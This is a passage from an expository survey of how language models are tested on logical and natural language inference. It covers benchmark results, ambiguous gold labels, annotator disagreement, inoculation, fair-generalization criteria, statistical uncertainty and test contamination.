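| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
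| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 87.9% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 90.9% | 92.4% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 85.9% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 77.8% | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 76.2% | 87.7% | 66.2% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 76.7% | 50.4% | 63.9% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3% | 68.1% | 54.7% | 57.5% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.6% |

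Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning stayed accurate even at the greatest depth and width. Between the easiest and hardest combinations of depth and width, accuracy fell by 9% for Qwen3.5-27B and 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. Distractors did more damage to the weaker models, and the added length was not the cause. Qwen3-32B lost 26 points with 20 distractors but only one point with a similar amount of irrelevant filler.

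Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 37 points. Without it, the model recognized only 12% of the false conclusions and labeled nearly all the others "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 30% of the false conclusions "unknown", although it got 98% of the true ones right. To label a conclusion false, a model has to find a contradiction, and the models often seem to have stopped before finding one.

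The best reasoning models of early 2026 therefore score near the maximum on ordinary syllogisms and on these longer arguments. The clearest remaining weaknesses are in models that are smaller or don't reason before answering, and in odd cases such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview's unicorn result. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Bad logic or ordinary reading?

DeepSeek-V3.2's low score on mathematics looks like a belief effect. With reasoning on, it failed 17% of the mathematics items even though it solved items with the same logical structure in all three other topics. In one failed item, a premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a number of the form 2ⁿ − 1). The model answered "true" because Mersenne numbers are odd, but the answer key has "unknown" because the premises don't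 include that fact.

The model's answer is defensible. If we keep the words' usual meanings, an even number can't be a Mersenne number, so the conclusion does follow. It fails to follow only if we treat "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number" as empty labels. Zheng and colleagues instructed their generator to choose mutually independent properties, and this pair breaks that rule. The prover could not detect this because its formulas contain no facts about odd and even numbers. Some of DeepSeek's errors may therefore be faults in the test, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 evidently judged nearly all such items by form alone.

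The rose example has the same problem. Given what the words mean, roses are flowers in every possible situation, so under the strict definition of entailment any premise entails that they are. The argument is invalid only if it is judged by its form. In the whale example, a reader may take "all mammals walk" as a loose generalization with exceptions, as people often do in conversation. Models fine-tuned on SNLI learned from workers who had been told to use their knowledge of the world, so it would be odd to expect the models to ignore such knowledge.

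The wording of the question can encourage this kind of reading. Poddar and colleagues asked models to reply "correct" or "incorrect", words that also describe whether a conclusion is true. They explained in the prompt that "correct" meant the conclusion follows from the premises, but they did not instruct the models to set aside outside knowledge.

This defence does not cover every error. The umbrella example fails on any reading, because a sentence about umbrellas does not support the claim that Paris is the capital of France, and the definition of Paris does not make it the capital. The defence is also weaker when the instructions are explicit. Evans and colleagues told participants to assume the premises were true and to accept only what followed logically, but belief still had a large effect. Participants who made these errors were reasoning badly by the standard they had been given,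 and so is a model that makes the same errors under the same instructions. Li and colleagues report that prompting did not solve the problem for their 7-billion-parameter model, whereas fine-tuning on placeholders reduced its content effect to the level expected from chance.

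## Which answer counts as correct when readers disagree

Even when nobody's knowledge of the world is at stake, a label can depend on how a reader takes an ordinary word. Of the six dogs in the GQNLI premise, five are running, so at most one can be sitting. Cui and colleagues label the hypothesis "Some dogs sit" neutral, but the correct label depends on how many dogs "some dogs" requires:

| "Some dogs sit" means | If the sixth dog sits | If it doesn't | Label |
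|---|---|---|---|
| At least one dog sits | true | false | neutral |
| At least two dogs sit | false | false | contradiction |

Cui and colleagues base their label on defining "some" as at least one. A model that reads the plural "dogs" as two or more will answer "contradiction" and be marked wrong. Both readings are defensible. Hardly anyone would describe a single sitting dog by saying "some dogs are sitting". But "No dogs are sitting" is false if one dog is sitting, so the plural doesn't always mean at least two.

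This item alone can't show whether a model that answered "contradiction" used the second reading or made a mistake, but a follow-up item could. If the premise added that the sixth dog is sitting, the model should switch to "entailment" if it reads "some dogs" as at least one and stay with "contradiction" if it reads the phrase as at least two, and any other answer would be hard to defend.

### Literal and implied meaning

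Another question is whether "some" rules out "all". When people hear that some students passed and conclude that some failed, they are relying on what linguists usually call an implicature, something a speaker suggests without literally saying it. One sign that this is an implicature is that the speaker can take it back. A speaker can consistently say "Some students passed, in fact all of them did", but not "Some students passed, in fact none of them did". Read literally, "Some students passed" is neutral about whether all did, but with the implicature included, it contradicts "All students passed".

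Similar choices affect three examples that Cui and colleagues give. The first and third are from GQNLI, and the second is from the Spanish part of XNLI, the translated version of MultiNLI.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Label on another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most villagers and most townsmen hate each other | All of them do | neutral ("most" allows "all") | contradiction ("most" but not all) |
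| More than three people were injured in a crash | 4 people were involved | neutral (exactly 4) | entailment (at least 4) |
| Between 50% and 65% of Americans worry about global warming | A few Americans do not | entailment (fewer than half) | contradiction (only a small number) |

The crash is one of the paper's opening examples of a model error, in which XLM-R, a multilingual model, answered "entailment". The gold label is right if "4 people" means exactly four, because five or more may have been involved, but the model is right if the phrase means at least four. Ordinary usage supports both readings. "She has three children" normally means exactly three, but someone with five signatures can truthfully say yes when asked if they have the three that a form requires.

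In the third example, the premise implies that at least 35% of Americans don't worry, which is more than a hundred million people. Most speakers wouldn't call that "a few". In GQNLI, the item belongs to the category "few", which Cui and colleagues define as fewer than half. But "few" and "a few" differ in English, where people say "few people came", but not "a few people came", to complain about the turnout.

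"Many" can mean a large number or a large share. If 300 of a city's million residents join a march, many people marched, but not many of the residents did. Researchers also classify the word differently. Cui and colleagues group it with "some", which a single example satisfies, while Choi's tagger for detecting the direction of inference labels it non-monotone.

Inferences with "only" are disputed too. If only Ann bought fruit, it doesn't strictly follow that only Ann bought apples, because Ann may have bought pears and no apples. But some semanticists hold that "only Ann bought apples" presupposes that Ann bought apples and asserts just that nobody else did. If we grant that Ann bought apples, the inference is valid.

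Researchers have argued since 2005 about whether an entailment test should count what speakers imply. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) recount the dispute in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Zaenen and colleagues wanted the task to distinguish entailment from implicature and to limit the use of world knowledge. Manning replied with an argument for the everyday standard, and he counted implicatures among the inferences that programs should model. The field never formally settled the question, but the large training sets followed Manning. A model trained on MultiNLI and tested on GQNLI is therefore judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on.

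### Fifty readers, then a hundred

If disagreement came only from careless workers, collecting more votes would reveal a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five corpora, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with 39 ratings each on average. They analysed each pair in these steps:

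1. Set ten ratings aside.
2. Fit a single bell curve to the others. This is the pattern to expect if everyone aims at the same answer and misses by varying amounts.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the same ratings, which allows for groups of people with different answers.
4. Check which version better predicts the ten ratings set aside. Extra curves that had only captured chance clusters would not help.

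One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, a second curve made up more than a fifth of the mixture, and fits with extra curves usually predicted the new ratings at least as well as fits with one. In one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and in another, about whether what someone "confesses" must be true.

Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. In a second experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski swapped a word in a Wikipedia sentence for a related one and showed raters the two words alone, the two sentences, or the whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Some of the increase may come from inattention, since longer texts take more effort to read, and the researchers call the result exploratory. But inattention should scatter ratings at random, so it probably doesn't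 explain why the evidence for separate groups of raters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

ChaosNLI has more votes per item and uses the usual three labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built it in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* by collecting 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI items whose gold label had won only three of the original five votes. Workers had to pass a test of five easy items, which 40% of applicants failed, and then answered hidden check questions throughout, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the remaining disagreement.

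The new majority differed from the gold label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. For some items, five votes had been too few. The original workers decided by three votes to two that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose "neutral". Workers remained divided on other items. Asked whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", 50 chose "entailment" and 50 "neutral". For the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis that some are very unhelpful, 25 chose "entailment", 49 "neutral" and 26 "contradiction". Some readers may take "can be" to imply that not all the offices are helpful.

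Nie and colleagues had a second group of people label 200 items from each set, again with 100 votes per item. The table compares that group's majority vote with RoBERTa-large, a leading model of the time.

| Items | Answers from | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| SNLI | second group of people | 77.5% | 94% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa-large | 67.4% | 63.5% |
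| MultiNLI | second group of people | 66% | 86% |

The model did about as well as the combined judgment of 100 people when scored on the original labels, but was 15 to 23 points behind on the new ones. A poor answer key can thus make a model look better or worse than it is.

The nine models tested, from DistilBERT to BART, answered about 90% of items correctly where people agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. Many of the errors that remained on SNLI and MultiNLI in 2020 were therefore on items with no clear majority to predict. Disagreement doesn't explain every error, since the second group of people matched the new majority far more often than the models did.

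### Do "not" and "most" divide readers?

Negation and quantifiers could plausibly cause more disagreement, because a reader who overlooks the direction of an inference will often choose a different label from one who tracks it. Choi looked for this in ChaosNLI by comparing 555 hypotheses that contain a word such as "not", "few" or "most" with 2,558 that contain no trigger for a downward or non-monotone position. The measure of disagreement was entropy:

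H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of workers who chose label i. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1.585 if the three labels get equal shares. It is 0.37 for the headphones item and 1 for the parachute item.

To compare the groups, Choi used Cliff's delta. Imagine drawing one hypothesis at random from each group, many times over:

δ = P(the one without a trigger has higher entropy) − P(it has lower entropy)

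The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means neither group tends to have more disagreement. Choi found −0.284, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.332 to −0.235. Ignoring ties, the hypothesis without a trigger had less disagreement in about 64% of draws.

This difference is small, and part of it has other causes. MultiNLI items are more disputed than SNLI items and also contain more triggers. Within MultiNLI alone, the difference between hypotheses with downward triggers and those without triggers was only −0.110. About one in nine of the hypotheses the tagger flagged contained no real trigger, as when it tagged the "little" in "little children" as a quantifier. Choi calculated that, in the worst case, such mistakes could mean the true difference is negligible. The kinds of trigger in a hypothesis explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy.

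Hypotheses that contained "some", a number or another logical operator, but no trigger, were about as disputed as those with no logical operator (δ = 0.007). The ambiguities that matter in GQNLI may rarely affect the label in ordinary pairs.

All of these items came from ChaosNLI, where the first five readers of every item had already disagreed. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, repeated the comparison on the full development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, which were not selected for disagreement. Each item had only five votes, so the outcome had four levels: no majority, or a majority of three, four or five votes. Before running the analysis, Choi predicted a negative delta, which would again mean more disagreement on hypotheses with a trigger.

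| Development set | Hypotheses with / without a trigger | Cliff's delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 551 / 9,435 | +0.032 | −0.011 to +0.075 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 3,329 / 6,671 | +0.045 | +0.024 to +0.066 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 3,402 / 6,544 | +0.059 | +0.038 to +0.079 |

Four further comparisons gave values from +0.030 to +0.058, so all seven went against the prediction. The seven aren't independent, because these four reuse the same data with some items removed or two sets merged. Choi had decided in advance that anything below 0.10 would be too small to matter, so Choi concludes that the predicted effect is absent, not that triggers make people agree.

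The first study measures how divided 100 readers are on items that had already split five readers three to two, while the second measures how often five readers split in the first place. Only about 15% of SNLI items and 16% of MultiNLI items had a three-to-two split, and a pattern among them need not hold for the rest. The studies also use different scales, so the sizes of the two deltas aren't comparable. Five votes are a coarse measure, which normally shrinks an effect without changing its direction.

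The same caution applies to any test that over-represents disputed items, including tests filtered against a strong adversary model. If readers disagree unusually often about negated items in such a test, that is not evidence that negation divides readers in general.

To check the tagger, Choi labelled 200 hypotheses by hand and disagreed with it on 25. About ten of these disagreements involved words whose classification semanticists dispute. Among the sentences with "only", Choi had marked four as downward and three as upward, while the tagger had classed "only" as non-monotone throughout.

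### Repairing the answer key

One remedy is to tell the model which reading to use. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) does this for "not" in sets of rules, where it often means "cannot be shown". Suppose that an alarm is on if the backup is not on, and the backup is on if the alarm is not on. These rules fit two situations, one with only the alarm on and one with only the backup on. Logic programmers have several established ways to answer "Is the alarm on?"

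| Reading | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept what holds in at least one situation | yes |
| Skeptical | Accept only what holds in every situation | no |
| Well-founded | Leave circular cases like this one undefined | undefined |
| Negation as failure (as in Prolog) | Try to prove the backup is on, and count failure as "not on" | the search never ends |

Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules and used solvers to compute the answers under each of the four readings. When the prompt named a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every item right, while three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. When the prompt named no reading, the two commercial models gave identical answers on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent situation existed and the answer was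 the same in all such situations. This policy is sensible, but it matches none of the four readings, so an answer key based on any one of them would mark some of the models' answers wrong.

Stating the intended reading in the prompt removes that unfairness, but the test then measures whether a model can apply a definition it has just been given. It no longer shows which reading the model uses when none is specified, as is usual outside a test. Bao and colleagues accept some loss of realism from their synthetic rules. For GQNLI, the prompt would also have to define "some", plurals, bare numbers, "few" and "many", which would make it less like ordinary language.

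Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, instead propose comparing a model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. For the parachute item, the ideal answer would be 50% "entailment" and 50% "neutral". On the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI, all nine models tested in 2020 gave probabilities slightly further from the human shares than if they had assigned one third to each label. More accurate models were not reliably closer to the human shares.

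Collecting 100 labels per item is expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to $0.50 for ten labels, which comes to as much as $5 per item. A more basic problem is that scoring a model against these labels treats people's mistakes as legitimate opinions. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences like "She began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing verb such as "reading". Annotators often disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. The same problem affects logic puzzles. People often accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, so a model that matched their votes would get a perfect score by repeating their mistakes.

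Dropping disputed items takes less work, but it also removes difficult items that do have a correct answer. Crowd workers did much worse than linguists on HANS, the word-overlap test, so a filter based on crowd agreement would discard many items with correct labels. Such a filter removed most of the crowd-written pairs for MED, the monotonicity test. The items that remain also tend to be those that models already get right. Five labels per item are too few to identify every disputed item. When Nie and colleagues collected 50 more labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original workers had agreed, the average entropy was 0.31, about the same as for a 94–6 split.

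Formal items avoid this disagreement. ProofGrid, a test suite by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, uses abstract symbols in place of everyday words and asks models to write, check or repair proofs. A program verifies each proof and finds the first real error, so correctness doesn't depend on readers' votes. Most of the tasks use propositional logic, which has "not", "and", "or" and "if" but no quantifiers, and the others use equations. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at deduction, but little evidence that a model understands "some", "few" or "only" in a sentence.

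Translating English sentences into formulas would bring back words like "some", along with the dispute over what they mean. The formula for "at least one dog sits" differs from the one for "at least two dogs sit", so whoever translates "Some dogs sit" has to choose between them before a program can check the answer.

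## Training gaps, repeated items and leaked answers

Even when the answer key is correct, the reason a model fails can be unclear. BERT scored far below chance on the downward items of MED, the monotonicity test, but its MultiNLI training data contained only 77 downward inferences. It may have been unable to learn such inferences or had too few examples to learn from. Testing the model again after giving it a few examples is one way to find out.

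### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, named this method after vaccination, in which a patient receives a small dose of a pathogen. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the adversarial one. The difference is the gap to explain.
2. Continue training on a small number of adversarial items. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes over the data.
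3. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

Liu and colleagues applied it to ESIM and Decomposable Attention, two pre-BERT networks trained on MultiNLI, with five of the stress tests that Naik and colleagues had built. They got all three of the outcomes they had described:

| Adversarial score | Original score | Suggested cause of the failure | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises and closes the gap | Stays high | The training data lacked such items | Word overlap, negation |
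| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The model can't adapt | Spelling errors, length |
| May rise or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Numerical reasoning |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, to close more than 90% of its gap on the negation test. It needed the same number on the word-overlap test. But the negation test adds the same ending, "and false is not true", to every hypothesis, so ESIM only had to learn to ignore it. The result is good evidence that an unfamiliar phrase caused the original failure, but it doesn't show that ESIM understood "not" before or after training on those examples.

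When neither score changes, Liu and colleagues infer a fundamental weakness in the model. This inference seems too strong, since a model that learns nothing from a few examples might still learn from many thousands. The length test also gives it little support, because ESIM's initial gap there was only 2.5 points.

On the numerical test, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples and Decomposable Attention after 750, but both became substantially worse on MultiNLI. A network is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. A program with three rules of this kind can score above 80% without doing any arithmetic. Naik and colleagues had taken the original low scores as evidence that models can't reason about numbers, but those scores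 and the high scores after inoculation are equally weak evidence about that ability.

Inoculation can also make a pre-trained model worse on the original test sets. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied it to RoBERTa-large on a task in which the premise is a table of facts. With 100 to 300 extra examples, the model improved on counterfactual items and on altered hypotheses whose labels had flipped, but its performance on the original test sets fell. This may be because shortcuts that still work on the original items fail on the altered ones.

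### When a generalization test is fair

Instead of adding examples after a failure, researchers can check beforehand whether the training data contain enough information to pass the test. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, give a formal criterion for this. They illustrate it with eight tiny sentences, built from "true", "false", "if... then" and an optional "not". Four are for training:

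| Training sentence | What it shows about "not" | What it shows about "if... then" |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then false | | result for true, false |
| If true, then not false | "not" applied to false | result for true, true |
| If false, then not true | "not" applied to true | result for false, false |
| If false, then true | | result for false, true |

One of the four test sentences is "If true, then not true". A learner can solve this new sentence in two steps, both covered by the training data. It first replaces "not true" with "false", then uses the result of "if true, then false". Without the third training sentence, no example would show what "not" does to a true statement, and we could infer nothing about the learner from a wrong answer.

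A training set is fair if a very simple learner could use it to get the whole task right. This learner knows how each sentence divides into parts, sees the correct result for every part during training, and memorizes those results in a table. Geiger and colleagues show that two earlier experiments fail this criterion. One held out every example of certain quantifier pairs, so no learner could have known how those pairs behave.

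They then built a much harder fair test, with sentences like "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock". Each sentence has two quantifiers from "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and may include a negation, adjectives and an adverb. A theorem prover computed the labels. The models trained on 500,000 sentence pairs, along with the correct relation between the corresponding parts of the two sentences in each pair. The memorizing learner scored 100%, but four standard neural networks scored between 47% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two networks designed to combine the premise and hypothesis step by step scored 80% and 90%.

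Missing information can't explain these failures. Geiger and colleagues blame the networks' architecture, because three of the four standard networks turn the premise and the hypothesis into separate lists of numbers before comparing them. Doubling the length of those lists made almost no difference to the results.

But the criterion only guarantees that the data are sufficient for a learner that already has the right structure. A network without it may learn another rule that fits every training example but fails on the test. Its failure is then evidence about which rules it tends to learn, not which rules it could represent. All six networks were also small and started from random weights, so the results are weak evidence about pre-trained models. The criterion is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders can't inspect their training data.

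### Logic or a learned template?

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) applied inoculation to a broader range of logic. A semantic fragment is a small, precisely defined part of a language for which a program can generate sentences and compute labels. Six of the eight fragments cover negation, "and" and "or", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparisons. The other two cover monotonicity, and the harder one uses up to three relative clauses and 14 quantifiers and negation words. Each logic fragment has 3,000 training items and 1,000 test items.

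They also changed the method, training many versions of each model with different settings and keeping the one with the best average of its old and new scores.

| Model | Logic, before | Logic, after | Monotonicity, before | Monotonicity, after | Change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% | 98.0% | 62.8% | 97.8% | −1.3 points |
| ESIM | 44.3% | 86.4% | 62.8% | 96.5% | −5.9 points |
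| Decomposable Attention | 42.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 93.5% | −6.7 points |

BERT improved after only a few minutes of extra training, so its earlier low scores mostly reflected a gap in its training rather than a limit on what it could learn. Clues in the hypotheses can't account for the improvement, because a simple network trained on the fragments but given only the hypotheses reached 49% on logic and 57% on monotonicity.

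It is less clear what BERT learned. The people and places in the logic test items are new, but the templates are the same as in training. Here are simplified versions of three negation templates, all with the premise "Dave has only visited Israel":

| Hypothesis | Label | A rule that ignores "only" and "didn't" |
|---|---|---|
| Dave didn't visit Israel | contradiction | same person, same place |
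| Dave didn't visit Russia | entailment | same person, different place |
| Bill didn't visit Israel | neutral | different person |

A model that compares names and ignores every other word gets all three right, however many new names the test introduces. We could detect this rule by dropping "only" from the premise. "Dave has visited Israel" is neutral about whether Dave visited Russia, but the rule would still produce "entailment".

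Some evidence suggests that BERT learned more than particular words. When Richardson and colleagues replaced all the nouns and verbs in the monotonicity items with ones absent from training, BERT remained accurate. But the sentence patterns stayed the same. Earlier results with similar training suggest that a model can learn a rule that covers more than its training examples but not all of the logic. After training on HELP, for instance, BERT got better at single reversals of inference and worse at double ones. Richardson and colleagues leave open how far their models' learning extends beyond the fragments.

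Pre-training can also make up for an apparent gap in the labelled data. On Glockner and colleagues' test of one-word changes, Richardson and colleagues' version of ESIM scored 68.7%, while BERT scored 94.3%, well above the 87.4% from always answering "contradiction". Both models had trained on SNLI, so the labelled examples alone don't explain the difference.

### How many problems are in 300 items?

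Cui and colleagues made GQNLI's 300 items from 100 problems by swapping words such as "dogs" and "cats". If a model gets the problem about dogs wrong, it will probably make the same mistake on the one about cats, so the second item adds little information.

The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the researchers had happened to write different items of the same kind. For accuracy p on n items that come in groups of m, it is:

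standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

Here ρ is the correlation between a model's results on items in the same group. If ρ is 0, swapping words creates a completely new problem, and the standard error of the best 2022 score on GQNLI, 48%, is 2.9 points. If ρ is 1, the model gets all versions of an item right or all wrong, and the standard error is 5.0 points. The true value is between these, since Cui and colleagues found a model whose answer changed when they changed the colours in an item.

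The 100 written problems aren't independent either, because they rest on only ten premises. The public copy of the French version on Hugging Face, *gqnli fr*, lists 20 different hypotheses for the premise about six dogs, five of which run. A model that assumes the sixth dog isn't running will mislabel at least six of the 20 hypotheses, including "All dogs run", "Every dog runs", "Some dogs do not run" and "Less than six dogs run", which are all neutral.

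The third row below also assumes a correlation of 0.1 between different problems that share a premise, and that each premise has the same number of problems. The 0.1 is invented, because nobody has measured the real correlation.

| Test and assumption | Accuracy | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQNLI, 300 independent items | 48% | 2.9 points | 42% to 54% |
| GQNLI, 100 independent problems | 48% | 5.0 points | 38% to 58% |
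| GQNLI, problems with the same premise correlated | 48% | 6.9 points | 34% to 62% |
| COLE's French version, 30 items | 70% | 8.4 points | 53% to 87% |

Under the third assumption, the best model of 2022 was barely distinguishable from guessing. The range for COLE, the French collection, includes nearly all the commercial models' scores on its GQNLI items. A test would need about 180 independent items for a ten-point difference between two such models to equal two standard errors, or somewhat fewer if both models tend to miss the same items.

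COLE's 30 items also raise a problem for anyone who trains on the rest. According to the dataset card, Hugging Face's *gqnli-fr*, all 300 pairs originally formed a single test set. Beauchemin and colleagues list 243 for training, 27 for development and 30 for testing. The main text of their paper gives no method for the division. If they drew it at random and each problem has three versions, the chance that a given test item has at least one other version in the training part is:

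1 − (56/299 × 55/298) ≈ 97%

Here 299 is the number of other items and 56 is the number of those outside the training part. A model could then do well by learning that the problem about dogs has the same answer as the one about cats. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split would prevent this, and keeping all items that share a premise together would be safer still. The split does not affect the published scores for the 95 models, because Beauchemin and colleagues tested them without training them on these items.

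### The same model, trained again

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because neural networks usually start from random weights. A large test doesn't remove this variation. Geiger and colleagues trained each of their networks five times and tested it on 10,000 items, enough to keep the sampling error of each run at half a percentage point or less.

| Network | Mean accuracy | 95% interval for the mean |
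|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, more complex | 90.3% | ±2.7 points |
| Step-by-step, simpler | 80.2% | ±7.7 points |
| Separate trees for each sentence | 53.7% | ±8.4 points |
| Average of word representations | 54.0% | ±0.3 points |

An interval of 7.7 points from five runs means that single runs typically differed from the average by six to nine points, depending on how the researchers calculated the interval. One run of the separate-tree network scored 65.8%, twelve points above its average. If Geiger and colleagues had trained each network only once, that run could have made the separate-tree network look much better than the other standard networks.

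These figures come from networks trained from scratch, and pre-trained models may vary more or less. Richardson and colleagues report that BERT's results depended on its training settings. They searched over learning rates, numbers of training steps and random seeds, and warn that versions other than the best often lost much of their accuracy on the original task. Their results therefore show what BERT can achieve after a careful search, and a single fine-tuning run will probably do worse.

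### 363,000 items from 363 templates

Generating items by program seems to solve the problem of small tests. *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) fills each of 363 templates 1,000 times. The templates cover 17 abilities, including negation, quantifiers, counting and reasoning about time. One template has the premise "[name 1] and [name 2] are [adjective]" and the hypothesis "[name 1] is [adjective]".

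| Model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI | MultiNLI | LoNLI |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 59.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2% | 68.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.3% | 69.9% |

If the 363,000 items were independent, the standard error on RoBERTa's score would be less than a tenth of a point. If a model instead passed or failed each template as a whole, the standard error would be 2.4 points. For a single ability, with about 21 templates on average, it could be as much as 11 points. Even these larger estimates may be too low, because Tarunesh and colleagues made many templates by varying others, for example by reordering the sentences of the premise.

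Filling one template 1,000 times is still useful because it can show that a model responds to words that shouldn't matter. In one template, accuracy was close to zero when the profession was "engineer" but reached 49% for "singer" with male names and 77% with female ones. A test with one example per template would not have shown these differences.

A program also lets researchers balance the test. In LoNLI, most keywords appear about equally often in entailments and contradictions, so a model gains less from a shortcut such as "not means contradiction". Because Tarunesh and colleagues did not select templates by a model's errors, LoNLI can be used to compare abilities more fairly than a set built against one model. Quantifiers, comparisons, numbers, time and space were among the hardest for the four models. RoBERTa gained only 2.9 points when its training also included SNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking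 set.

Generating items from templates also has drawbacks. Neutral items are hard to generate automatically, so LoNLI has few of them, and a model that seldom answers "neutral" loses few points. One of the researchers wrote all the templates in about 40 hours, and the others checked them. Independent annotators then labelled only five of the 1,000 examples from each template. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, but an unusual combination of words could still produce a strange sentence among the examples they didn't label.

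### When the answers are public

A model may also have seen the test items during training, which researchers call contamination. Large language models are trained on huge amounts of text from the web, where most of these test sets are freely available. Beauchemin and colleagues think it highly probable that the models they tested had trained on parts of COLE's datasets, possibly including the test items. They didn't measure this, so they can't say how much contamination raised any score.

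Hiding test labels is little help once they are public elsewhere. COLE's website withholds its test labels to discourage cheating, but the labels for all 300 French GQNLI pairs are on Hugging Face, in plain text beside the sentences. Other researchers also copy test items into new datasets. ISLRN's registry entry *FOLLIE* (2026) describes a French collection that combines pairs from GQNLI-FR and several other inference tests, includes their gold labels, and adds a logical formula for each sentence. A company that removed only the original GQNLI files from its training data would miss this copy.

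Even so, a model can see an item in training without memorizing its answer. The commercial models in COLE mostly scored between 57% and 73% on the GQNLI items, so they had not memorized all 30 labels. They could have memorized a few, which would be hard to detect. A model that memorized three labels it would otherwise have got wrong would score ten points higher.

Researchers could look for memorized answers by changing a detail that affects the label. If the premise about dogs began with five dogs instead of six, these labels would change:

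| Hypothesis | Published label, six dogs | New label, five dogs |
|---|---|---|
| All dogs run | neutral | entailment |
| Less than six dogs run | neutral | entailment |
| Some dogs sit | neutral | contradiction |
| Between six and seven dogs run | neutral | contradiction |

A model that recalls the published answers will keep replying "neutral", while one that counts will do about equally well on both versions. A model that habitually answers "neutral" would show the same fall in accuracy as one that recalls the answers, so a fall would not prove contamination. Detecting a moderate effect would also require far more than 30 items.

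A program can generate any number of new items and compute their labels. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, who generated the prompts about large and small circles, released their code so that others could extend or update the dataset. If researchers generate items after a model's release, the model can't have memorized the answers to those items. It may still have learned the template, as BERT may have done with the logic fragments, so generated items offer much better protection when the sentence patterns change along with the words.

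Private test sets can protect both the items and the patterns, and Beauchemin and colleagues plan one for COLE. This protection is limited because testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to the company that runs it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. Readers could question GQNLI's labels for "some dogs" and "a few Americans" only because Cui and colleagues had published them. One compromise is to publish a labeled sample and a description of how the researchers built the set, and to keep the rest private until a new set replaces it.

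## Whether a correct answer comes from the right computation

Even a private test with a flawless answer key records only labels, and different procedures can produce the same labels. For example, a rule that only compares names gives the right answers on the templates about Dave and Israel. Researchers can add items that this rule gets wrong, but another faulty rule may pass those. If they have access to the model's weights, they can instead examine the computation behind the answer.

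### Copying part of one run into another

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. These lists are the model's internal state. Anyone proposing a theory of how the model reaches its answers has to state what some of those numbers represent.

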